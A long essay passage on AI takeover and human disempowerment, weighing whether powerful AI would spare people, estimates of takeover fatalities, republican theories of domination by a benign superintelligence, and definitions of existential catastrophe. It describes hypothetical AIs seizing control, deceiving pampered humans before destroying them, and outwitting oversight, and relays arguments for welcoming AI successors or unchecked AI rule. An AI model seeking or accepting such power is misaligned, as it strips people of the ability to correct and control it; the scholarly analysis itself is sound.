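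People could lose control and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth or grow richer, with less crime and better public services, while their share of the decisions shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before, yet remain marginal in the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues would consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. It closely resembles benign domination, except that nobody in particular rules.

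In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making goods for people when these are unprofitable. Some things, such as virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs, might stay cheap while food and housing become unaffordable. People would starve in a booming economy because their labour would no longer earn enough to buy food, much as a famine can kill the poor in a country that is exporting grain.

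For a long time, people could stop all this if they agreed to, so the technology behind it would not yet be prepotent. But any firm or country that held back alone would fall behind, which makes it hard to say when human dominance would end. It might last until armies and power stations no longer needed people if dominance depends on what a united humanity could do, but it might end decades earlier if it depends on what people can manage given their actual rivalries. The control definition does not settle which standard to use, and in a gradual scenario, whether a catastrophe has happened yet depends on that choice.

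*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. It may not, because mass unemployment could bring riots, bank failures or a government elected to shut the data centres, and any of these might slow the technology down. But an interruption would help only if people used it to regain their power. Sienicki and Sienicki make the ability to recover their test of permanent disempowerment, so handing decisions to machines does not qualify if people can still take the decisions back, replace the machines and reform the institutions.

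Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, although they believe people can still intervene. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, one of them wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction, by a fast or slow route, could be more likely than not.

### From a changed Earth to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for loss of control as evidence for extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, and even an unprecedented disaster would leave some of them with a chance to adapt. An argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why every group of survivors would die out.

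Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, writes in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined three scenarios, involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In its 2025 report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team concluded that extinction in these scenarios would be implausible unless someone was trying to cause it, and difficult even then.

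This is good evidence against the idea that a single accident would kill everyone. It is weaker evidence about prepotent technology, because nobody could stop it after the first disaster. Critch and Krueger's argument for extinction, which they call the human fragility argument, is based on changes that keep accumulating. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, low radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines can already work on the sea bed, in space and on Mars, where people could survive only with machines to protect them. Since a prepotent technology would transform the whole planet, and most possible transformations would fail to meet at least one of these human needs, Critch and Krueger conclude that it would probably kill everyone unless its makers took care to prevent this.

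Invented numbers show its force. Suppose that survival depends on five conditions: enough oxygen, liquid water, a tolerable temperature, a tolerable air pressure and no lethal poisons. Suppose also that each condition holds in a tenth of all the states the Earth could be in, and that the conditions are independent, meaning that one is no more likely to hold where another does. The share of states in which people could live is then

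(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

The conditions are not independent. Water is liquid only within certain temperatures and pressures, so a planet with seas is more likely to suit people in other ways. If liquid water guaranteed a tolerable temperature and pressure, only three independent conditions would remain, and the share would rise to 1 in 1,000, which is still too small to change the conclusion.

A more serious weakness is that the argument treats the planet as drawn at random, whereas a machine ruler would start with the present Earth, where all five conditions already hold. The risk depends on how far it would then change them. Suppose that each condition independently has a 99 per cent chance of surviving any given decade of machine rule. The chance that all five survive the decade is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which is far better than 1 in 100,000. That chance falls to about 61 per cent over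 a century and about 8 per cent over five centuries. Starting from a habitable planet therefore only delays the danger if the changes continue and nobody corrects them.

One could object that the calculation assumes the ruler does not care whether the oxygen runs low, whereas a ruler that wanted people to live could measure the air and repair it. Critch and Krueger accept that people could survive a prepotent technology if its makers had taken enough care, but they do not claim to know how much would be enough. They mention one theory of industrial accidents, according to which failures are to be expected in any complex, tightly connected system, and other research on hazardous organisations that have run for decades without an incident. They say it is difficult to quantify the risk from any particular system without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe.

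The fragility argument therefore shows that a ruler's harmless temperament would not be enough to keep people alive, though it does not show that a kind ruler would kill them. The ruler would have to keep the planet habitable on purpose, indefinitely, and notice its own mistakes. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Critch and Krueger cite that treaty as a success of human coordination. It was possible because people still controlled the factories. Under a ruler they could not overrule, people could only report the damage and hope the ruler agreed.

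### Would powerful AI trade with people, or ignore them?

Many creatures of very unequal power live side by side. Large reef fish let small cleaner fish pick parasites from their mouths, and people ignore most of what lives in the deep sea. Greater power makes it easier to destroy a weaker party, but also easier to trade with it or avoid it. On this view, superior ability alone is no reason to expect a massacre.

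The comparison with the deep sea is less reassuring when the stronger party is remaking the planet. People have driven many species extinct without disliking them or even knowing they existed, usually by clearing the land they lived on. Being ignored keeps a species safe only if its habitat is left alone, and a prepotent technology changes the Earth so much that there may be no undisturbed place left for humans.

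Some optimists answer that the machines could go elsewhere, since the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies by imagining superintelligent machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up only that much. This is like asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but Yudkowsky points out that this gives him no reason to pay.

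Could people earn the sunlight by trading for it? Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the efficient country needs 26 hours and the inefficient one needs 50. If the efficient country makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and its partner needs 45.

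The law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking the weaker party's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered. People would be in the same position if machines could produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

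A story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this to rulers that seem kind. After a war, AI systems built to run companies govern the surviving humans. They make people's lives pleasant and entertaining, and many people fall in love with the AI systems assigned to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the rulers build robots that can run the economy without human help. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate matters of security. When the robots are ready, the rulers turn all living things, including humans, into fuel and building material. As with Butler's machines, people can count on good treatment only while the rulers need them. The story is fiction, so it cannot show how likely this is, but it shows why a long period of good treatment would be poor evidence of a ruler's intentions.

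Others doubt that AI would want to rule. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* answers Russell's gorilla problem by pointing out that natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, shaped both gorillas and humans. The essay compares AI systems to dogs instead. Breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing, which produced mostly friendly animals, and companies similarly try to remove behaviour that their customers dislike. The essay concedes that competition among companies and armies is also a kind of selection, and that an army could breed vicious machines on purpose. According to the essay, AI remains domesticated as long as people decide which systems get built and released.

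That condition is itself a form of human control, so the argument gives a reason to think that people might never lose control, but is less informative about what would happen if they did. Yudkowsky also denies that a machine needs an aggressive temperament to be dangerous. The chess program Stockfish has no emotions, yet it fights for every pawn because taking pawns helps it win. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and an AI that gave up easily would not manage it, so they have a reason to train for persistence, even if they also train for politeness.

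### What it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would destroy them. It could use the energy in plants and animals, and even if it left them alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the Sun. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival if left to themselves.

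Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that Soares had left out how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. It would mainly gain time, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow its industry by about a month. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared even slightly about the civilisation that made it, that concern could outweigh the gain. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50 per cent than 99.

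Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but they draw opposite conclusions. The small share matters only if the AI wants people to live at all, and they disagree about how likely that is. They also disagree about what a faint concern for people would achieve. A billionth of everything an AI could eventually reach might be an entire galaxy. An AI that would give up one star for humanity, but not a hundred billion, would let people die. Soares adds that an AI with a faint concern for humans might satisfy it by creating an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as survival.

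The fear of a rival superintelligence is easier to answer. Another commenter replied to Soares that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that these would use little energy compared with a human body. People would then survive but have no prospect of regaining control.

Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is war between AI systems. An AI without competitors would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but one racing an equal could lose everything. A weak AI might also kill more people than a strong one, because it could not otherwise be sure of winning. If this is right, people would be safest under a single AI ruler that had no rivals and nothing to fear from humans, but they would also have the least chance of removing it.

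Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough estimates for these possibilities, considering only takeovers by AI systems that have badly departed from their developers' intentions. It gives an 85 per cent chance that such systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because of a race between AIs. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, the notes put the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 per cent. Fighting during the takeover adds about 5 percentage points, and an AI that actively wants people dead adds about 4, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of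 humanity.

Redwood Research describes its notes on this very speculative subject as low-effort, and a reader who commented on them put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, extinction would become the most likely outcome. The notes also define death broadly enough that an AI ruler could cause many deaths while leaving every human body healthy. They count people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without informed consent so that they approve of it, and the change either makes them extremely different people or is one they would have considered as bad as dying.

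Redwood Research also estimates about a 30 per cent chance that the AI would care a good deal more about people and give their survival more than a thousandth of the weight in its decisions. Such an AI would probably go to some trouble to keep them alive. But even if humanity survives, Redwood Research expects it to be disempowered and its long-term future to be much less good.

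## Whether a kind ruler still dominates

Suppose people survive the loss of control and the machine in charge treats them well. Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, holds that they would still be unfree because the machine could treat them badly whenever it chose. Critics reply that a good enough ruler might be worth having anyway.

### Freedom as having no master

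Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the theory in recent decades, traces it to ancient Rome in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). A Roman slave depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*, and the Romans thought this dependence made the slave completely unfree, however much latitude the master allowed. A free person could choose within a standard range of matters regardless of what anyone else wanted, and the law protected them in doing so.

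The rival view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* compares the two views using a slave whose master means well and mostly leaves the slave alone. Under negative liberty, this slave is fairly free, and would become freer by learning to read the master's moods and stay out of trouble. Republicans accept that the slave would then be better off, but they think the slave's freedom grows only when the master's power shrinks.

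They say the same of a colony that its imperial rulers mostly ignore. After a successful revolt, the new government may interfere more than the empire did, by passing more laws, but most people would still say the country had gained its freedom.

Sceptics, perhaps beginning with William Paley in 1785, reply that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for being safe from interference. Republicans answer that interference can be made unlikely either by improving the master's character or by reducing the master's power over others. Only the second gives people freedom in the republican sense, and building a friendly superintelligence is an attempt at the first. This answer shows that non-domination differs from safety from interference, but not that the difference would matter to somebody whose master was certain to stay kind. Much of the dispute about AI depends on that case.

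### When power counts as domination

Sparrow builds his argument on a definition from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It has the capacity to interfere.
- It can interfere on an arbitrary basis.
- It can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit counts more than force as interference. He includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving people about it, manipulating how they understand it and credibly threatening any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for criticising the government has the power to interfere even if the worker speaks freely at every election, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. Since manipulation counts, a ruler that manipulated people into pressing its preferred button would be interfering, but the numerical measures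 of control do not capture this.

"Arbitrary" means unchecked, not random. A master's power over a slave is arbitrary even though the slave can often predict what the master will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main accounts of what counts as a check. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everybody knows about. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the democratic account with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is acting on her instructions and she can end the arrangement tomorrow.

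States can meet the same standard. A democratic government taxes people and restricts what they do, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest decisions that go against their interests or ideas. In the passages Sparrow quotes from Pettit's 1997 book, this must happen in public discussion, where people can speak for themselves and challenge any idea that guides the state.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Sparrow takes the test to show whether people feel dominated, and assumes that such feelings are usually accurate. Pettit now makes it depend on whether people have good reason for fear, whatever they feel. Feelings can mislead, as when a timid citizen fears others without cause or a brave slave is unafraid. Someone may also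 learn only afterwards that another person had power over them, and then realise they were less free than they had thought. This matters for benign domination because people who had grown up under a kind machine might feel no fear of it and still have reason to.

The test doesn't require absolute security. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted and ostracised, may be enough to stop rich people from using some of their powers. These pressures probably wouldn't restrain a machine that didn't need anyone's good opinion.

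### Three ways of making the machine safe to live under

Sparrow's main argument is that a superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree, even if it never harmed anyone and granted every request. In his view, freedom requires that nobody has unchecked power over people's choices. A superintelligence would have such power, because it would be able to interfere in those choices and to defeat human attempts to limit it. He takes this premise about its abilities from the literature on friendly AI, where the reason for wanting a superintelligence to be friendly is that it would be hard to restrain.

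One proposal is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Pettit similarly objects to paternalism because the helper acts on its own interpretation of what is good for someone and treats that person's interpretation as inferior.

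Another proposal is for the AI to ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service working for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, because AI can often serve as a tool for human goals. But he holds that power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. Citizens who remain unconvinced by a government's reasons must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they could not prevent it from ending the consultation.

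Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that republican freedom is impossible because a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, argue that this argument fails. If Simpson is right, nobody has ever been perfectly free, so a superintelligence would not be ending such freedom. Still, a crowd can dominate an individual only if enough of its members agree to take part, whereas a single machine could do so without anyone's agreement.

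The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI designed never to want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that the machine could still "eat" people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its whims. To preserve freedom, the AI would have to be unable to act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever forming the desire. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would really be an agent. If its motives could never change, any mistake in its understanding of human interests would also be permanent.

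This answer fits awkwardly with his reply to the first proposal, where he required that people be able to resist. They could not resist a machine incapable of wanting to harm them any more than one that merely happened not to want to. If the incapacity would be enough for freedom, then resistance is not always necessary. A publicly known and unbreakable limit on the machine's goals might satisfy the procedural account of arbitrary power, but it would not satisfy the democratic account unless people kept some control over the limit after the machine was running.

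### When reform has nothing to work on

When an institution dominates people, republicans usually propose to reform it by narrowing its mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing its officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether such measures would work on a superintelligence. He imagines a system that tries to carry out its mandate and has authority only over a specified matter, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew its authority periodically. He finds that the system would still have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, because that capacity comes from the gap in ability between it and humans, which institutional reform would not close.

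Central banks are an example of oversight where the gap in ability is small. Legislators can see whether a bank is meeting its inflation target, question its governor with help from their own economists, and change its mandate. In Rost's case, they would have to question a system whose reasoning they could not follow and override one that could outwit them. Rost also discusses Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. A Roman dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. Such pressure might not work on a superintelligence.

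Rost concludes that the theory needs development before it can handle this case. Pettit's idea of contesting a decision rests on the assumption that the two sides have roughly comparable minds, so that people can tell when a ruler is abusing its power. Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same standards, so not everything fails them. But all the institutions he tests are run by humans, so their results don't show that any superintelligence could pass.

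One possible remedy is to have several superintelligences check one another, which Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need. Whether this would make people free again depends on which account of arbitrary power one accepts. People might be free on the procedural account if rivalry reliably held each machine to publicly known rules, but not on the democratic account, because they would control none of the machines. Any independence they had would last only while the machines balanced one another, like that of a small country between large neighbours.

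### Would the same argument count against God?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and asks whether this would be so bad. He sets out Sparrow's reasoning in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
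4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third step depends on the claim that such a machine could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck replaces the machine with God throughout and finds that the argument works just as well. It then follows that people should not want God to exist.

To avoid the details of any one religion, Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. On this conception God is also perfectly good, because God would know which action was best and no irrational influence would prevent God from choosing it. Luck's argument requires only a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the machine. Even a God who never intervenes in the world would be enough, provided that God could intervene.

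Each of Sparrow's answers then applies to God. God's goodness would not prevent domination, since a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Consulting people would not prevent it either, because nobody could overthrow God if the consultation went badly. People could also hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Luck also disputes Sparrow's doubt that an AI with fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, yet nobody denies that they are agents. Most philosophers likewise regard a God who cannot have immoral desires as an agent.

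The argument is a problem only for people who would like God to exist, since those who would rather there were no God can accept its conclusion. Luck thinks that for everyone else at least one premise must be false, and he suggests it is the first.

Luck also mentions that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures" or "machine-like creatures" could sustain a republic without domination, but allows that this may have been a figure of speech about human weakness. Even taken literally, the remark would not show that Pettit approved of such a ruler, because someone with exactly the right character for an office could still dominate people by holding it without a check.

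The comparison between God and a friendly AI is weakest on the most important point, whether the ruler will stay good. Swinburne's God is good by definition, so a being that might turn cruel would not be that God. An AI's goodness would depend on what its makers managed to build, and that goodness might not last. The word "friendly" describes the AI's motives at one time, and Sparrow objects that nothing would force it to keep acting on them. Someone can therefore want a perfectly good God to exist and consistently fear an AI that has been good so far.

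Whether God dominates anyone may also depend on this difference. If freedom requires only that the more powerful party be incapable of abusing its power, then a God who cannot do wrong might leave people free, while a machine that merely chooses to do right would not. Luck would reply that God's inability to do wrong doesn't make people's interests safe, because a good God might act against them for some greater good. On the democratic account, even a God who cannot do wrong dominates people, because they have no control over what God does. A republican who holds that account has to accept that God dominates people or find some other reason to welcome God's rule. One possible reason is that a creator has a claim over what it created, which in the case of AI would favour people over the machine.

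### Two futures for the galaxy

If the first premise is false, there must be cases in which people should want less than complete freedom. Luck offers two possible futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform humanity. Despite the machine's efforts, people become decadent and fearful, and they decide to strike first at every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack.

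Luck judges the second future better, though not better for humanity as measured by humanity's interests at that time. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a dominator would not interfere with every wrong. It would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, for example, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly.

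The second future is plainly better, but a republican can agree for a republican reason. In the first future, humanity dominates or kills everyone else in the galaxy, so someone who wants as little domination as possible, wherever it occurs, should be glad when the machine prevents this. The example therefore counts against a demand for unlimited human freedom, which republicans do not make. Pettit says that the basic liberties must be choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, so they could not include exterminating one's neighbours.

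The example also leaves out a third future, in which people foresee their own corruption and order the machine in advance to block any attack on others. The machine would then be like Bob with the keys, acting on instructions from the people it restrains. Luck could answer that people determined to attack would cancel the order and wait 24 hours. The order would be sure to stop them only if it were irrevocable or somebody else shared control over it. This is his strongest point, because it identifies a benefit that people might get only by permanently giving up control. But it supports a power to prevent atrocities, and gives little support to a machine that could also decide where people live, what they study and whether they have children, unless no machine could have the first power without the others.

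### Parents and children

Luck's other support is the example of parenting, which he uses only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Parents dominate their children, and few people think children should be free of that power. He cites Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, for the claim that removing all such power would do children more harm than good. He notes that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves.

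Gheaus supports that limited claim. Young children cannot consent to the power adults have over them or be expected to control it, so she judges that power by whether it tracks the children's interests. Even by this standard, some domination is unavoidable. Carers make many quick decisions about meals, bedtimes and outings, and sometimes put their own minor interests first. Monitoring carers closely enough to prevent this would destroy the intimacy children need.

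Her conclusions offer a kind ruler much less support, however. She thinks the remaining domination is regrettable and that society should minimize it. She objects most strongly to parents' right to exclude other adults from their children's lives, because it gives parents a monopoly of care. She proposes compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that every child has lasting relationships with several adults who cannot exclude one another. A child who is poorly cared for at home could then turn to someone else. The closest equivalent for AI would be several independent systems, none of which could shut out the others. A superintelligence with no rivals would have the kind of monopoly she wants to abolish.

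Gheaus also denies that parents' virtue can replace such protections, since the evidence of abuse and neglect shows how often it fails. And she does not think power is justified merely because people would be worse off without the person who holds it. Even very bad parents are usually better for a child than no carers, but that did not justify Roman fathers' power of life and death over their children. Likewise, making people richer and healthier would not by itself justify a machine's unchecked power over them.

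The most obvious difference is that children grow up. Carers are supposed to help them become independent, and Gheaus requires carers to let them make more of their own choices as they mature. Parental power is tolerable partly because good parents use it to bring it to an end. Benign domination has no built-in end, and if the machine kept improving, the gap between it and people would widen. The comparison would hold better if the machine tried to make people capable of governing themselves and gave up its power in stages, but it would then be a temporary guardian, and humanity would eventually regain control.

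Another difference is whether the dominator could stop. In a blog post, *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus observes that a benevolent slave-owner who reads Pettit can free the slaves, whereas a parent who handed a child over to the state would hardly serve the child's interests. A kind AI might be in either position. If it could dismantle itself and leave behind its cures and inventions, people could ask why it had not done so, as they could ask a slave-owner. If people had come to depend on it for food and power, its departure might kill them, and it would be closer to the parent, though its own rule might have made them helpless.

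### Who could tell whether the ruler was the right kind?

Luck argues that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided that the agent reducing that freedom would leave people as free as possible and interfere only for the right reasons. He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would meet these conditions.

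Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. Rost's analysis can support the second half of their objection. To know that a ruler interferes only for the right reasons, people would have to assess its reasons or at least judge its record. A superintelligence might reason in ways they could not follow, and it could anticipate and influence the measures they used to judge its results. People might then have the same evidence whether or not it interfered only for the right reasons.

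This doesn't refute Luck's conditional claim. Rule by a perfectly good agent might be acceptable even if nobody could ever recognise one, but then the claim gives little guidance about any particular machine. Luck also reports a finding by the psychologists Karataş and Cutright that people view AI more favourably after thinking about God, which he hopes to use to challenge Sparrow. The finding could equally be a reason for caution, since a machine does not become more trustworthy because its subjects have been thinking about religion.

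### Being unfree and suffering a catastrophe

The claim that benign domination makes people unfree is easy to confuse with the claim that this unfreedom is a catastrophe. If freedom means having no master, and nobody could check the machine, the first claim follows almost directly. The second needs a further judgment about how bad this kind of unfreedom is. Luck in effect grants the first claim and denies the second. Someone who believes in negative liberty could instead say that people are free while the machine leaves them alone, but that the risk of it turning on them is catastrophic.

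In Pettit's theory, how bad domination is depends on which choices it affects. He writes that domination of a single choice "may always be pro tanto bad", meaning bad as far as it goes, though other things may outweigh it. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, associating with others and moving house. A machine that could overrule people only about mining asteroids would dominate some choices without making anyone a slave. The machine Sparrow describes could reach every basic liberty, so its power would be clearly objectionable under Pettit's theory. But so is the position of workers whose employers can punish them for their politics, and few people would call that a catastrophe.

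Other republicans leave room for trade-offs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates every detail of life under known, non-arbitrary rules. Nobody there has a master, but most people would not want to live in it. Non-domination therefore cannot be all that matters, and republicans have not agreed on how much weight to give it against other goods. Sparrow calls the arrival of superintelligence disastrous, but he accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets. The benefits would have to be spectacular, and people should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

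According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks subordination is a more serious evil than domination. Subordination means standing below another person in a social hierarchy, and it can arise only between individual human beings who have a real relationship, so a machine could not subordinate anyone, however powerful it was. Kolodny's view does not excuse benign domination, since he allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right. But it makes the comparison with slavery less exact, because part of what was terrible about slavery was that human beings treated other human beings as their inferiors.

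Republican theory also does not quite support the control definition. That definition concerns humanity's rank among species and machines, whereas Pettit is concerned with whether individual people have a master. If humans and machines were equally powerful and each could check the other, humans would no longer be dominant, but nobody would have a master. This would be a catastrophe under the control definition, but republicans would have no reason to call it one. Conversely, people ruled by a human dictator would have a master even though humanity remained dominant.

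The lightly governed American colonies are a useful comparison for republicans who want to call benign domination a catastrophe. The scientist and minister Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the colonists were in servitude, because a government that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. Few people would say that this power alone made life in the colonies a catastrophe. The colonists could revolt, and within a few years they did, whereas subjects of a superintelligence would have no way to revolt and no free country to help them or take them in. Their domination would be universal and permanent, and both features make it worse than anything Priestley described. How much worse depends on what freedom adds to a life that is already safe, healthy and content.

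## Whether benign domination is a catastrophe when judged by value

Philosophers who study existential catastrophe usually judge an event by how much of the future's potential value it destroys. On this approach, a loss of freedom matters to the extent that it makes the future worse. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the main ways to define the term precisely. Benign domination is not one of her examples, but her candidate definitions give different results when applied to it.

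### Extinction, and whose

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Benign domination doesn't qualify, because people survive it. Greaves rejects this definition for two other reasons. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is also not bad in itself, because humans could slowly evolve into a different species without anyone suffering a disaster.

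Greaves then applies the same reasoning to rivals. If an AI or a mutated competitor replaced humans as the dominant species, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided the newcomers had what she thinks makes humans matter, which is intelligence and sentience (the capacity to have experiences and so to fare well or badly). She therefore proposes defining existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. On this definition, even killing every human might not be an existential catastrophe if sentient machines flourished afterwards, although it would still be a monstrous crime. She adds in a footnote that the successor need not be sentient itself, so long as it creates large numbers of other beings whose lives go very well.

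This is close to the reverse of the control definition, under which the replacement of humans as the dominant species is itself the catastrophe. For Greaves, whether it is a catastrophe depends on who replaced humans and what happened next. Anyone who agrees with her has to show that benign domination would make the future worse, not just that humans would no longer be dominant, before calling it an existential catastrophe.

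### Whether to welcome AI successors

Some people in AI would welcome a successor to humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it was so bad that humans are not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He considered it arrogant to expect the human form to last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win, and called him a "specieist" for objecting. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports both remarks and replies to them.

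The case for machine successors is stronger when nobody is killed. If machines can have lives that matter, reserving the future for humans looks like favouritism, and parents expect their children to inherit the world. Machines might also govern better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the scenario in which people lose influence without a takeover, describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and argues that AI with the right aims could do better on every count. It adds that people might gain effective control of their situation by relying on such AI, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

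Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they deny that the first one people manage to build would be a worthy heir. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Most possible minds do not value variety, so the first superintelligence might use up the available resources and prevent any other civilisation from arising. Soares illustrates the concern with a parable in which a superintelligence burns the Earth for fuel and then builds galaxies full of puppet shows. The shows are intricate and no two are alike, but they have no audience, because the AI never felt anything and dismantled itself long ago.

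A benign ruler would avoid the worst of this, since people at least would still be living well. But the parable shows that "benign" guarantees little when it refers only to the treatment of people. A ruler could keep eight billion humans happy on Earth and turn the rest of the galaxy into puppet shows, wasting nearly everything that an impartial observer hoped the future would contain. If the ruler were conscious and had a rich life of its own, however, that would count in its favour.

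### Actual value and expected value

Many of the outcomes people fear would leave survivors. Greaves mentions a nuclear war that reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, a permanent totalitarian regime, and a climate that supports far fewer people for as long as the species lasts. To include such cases, she considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value against immediate, painless extinction.

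This yardstick assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt it, for instance because they think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who are never born lose nothing. They would need a different yardstick, and they might struggle to say who is harmed in a world where a machine rules and everyone is content.

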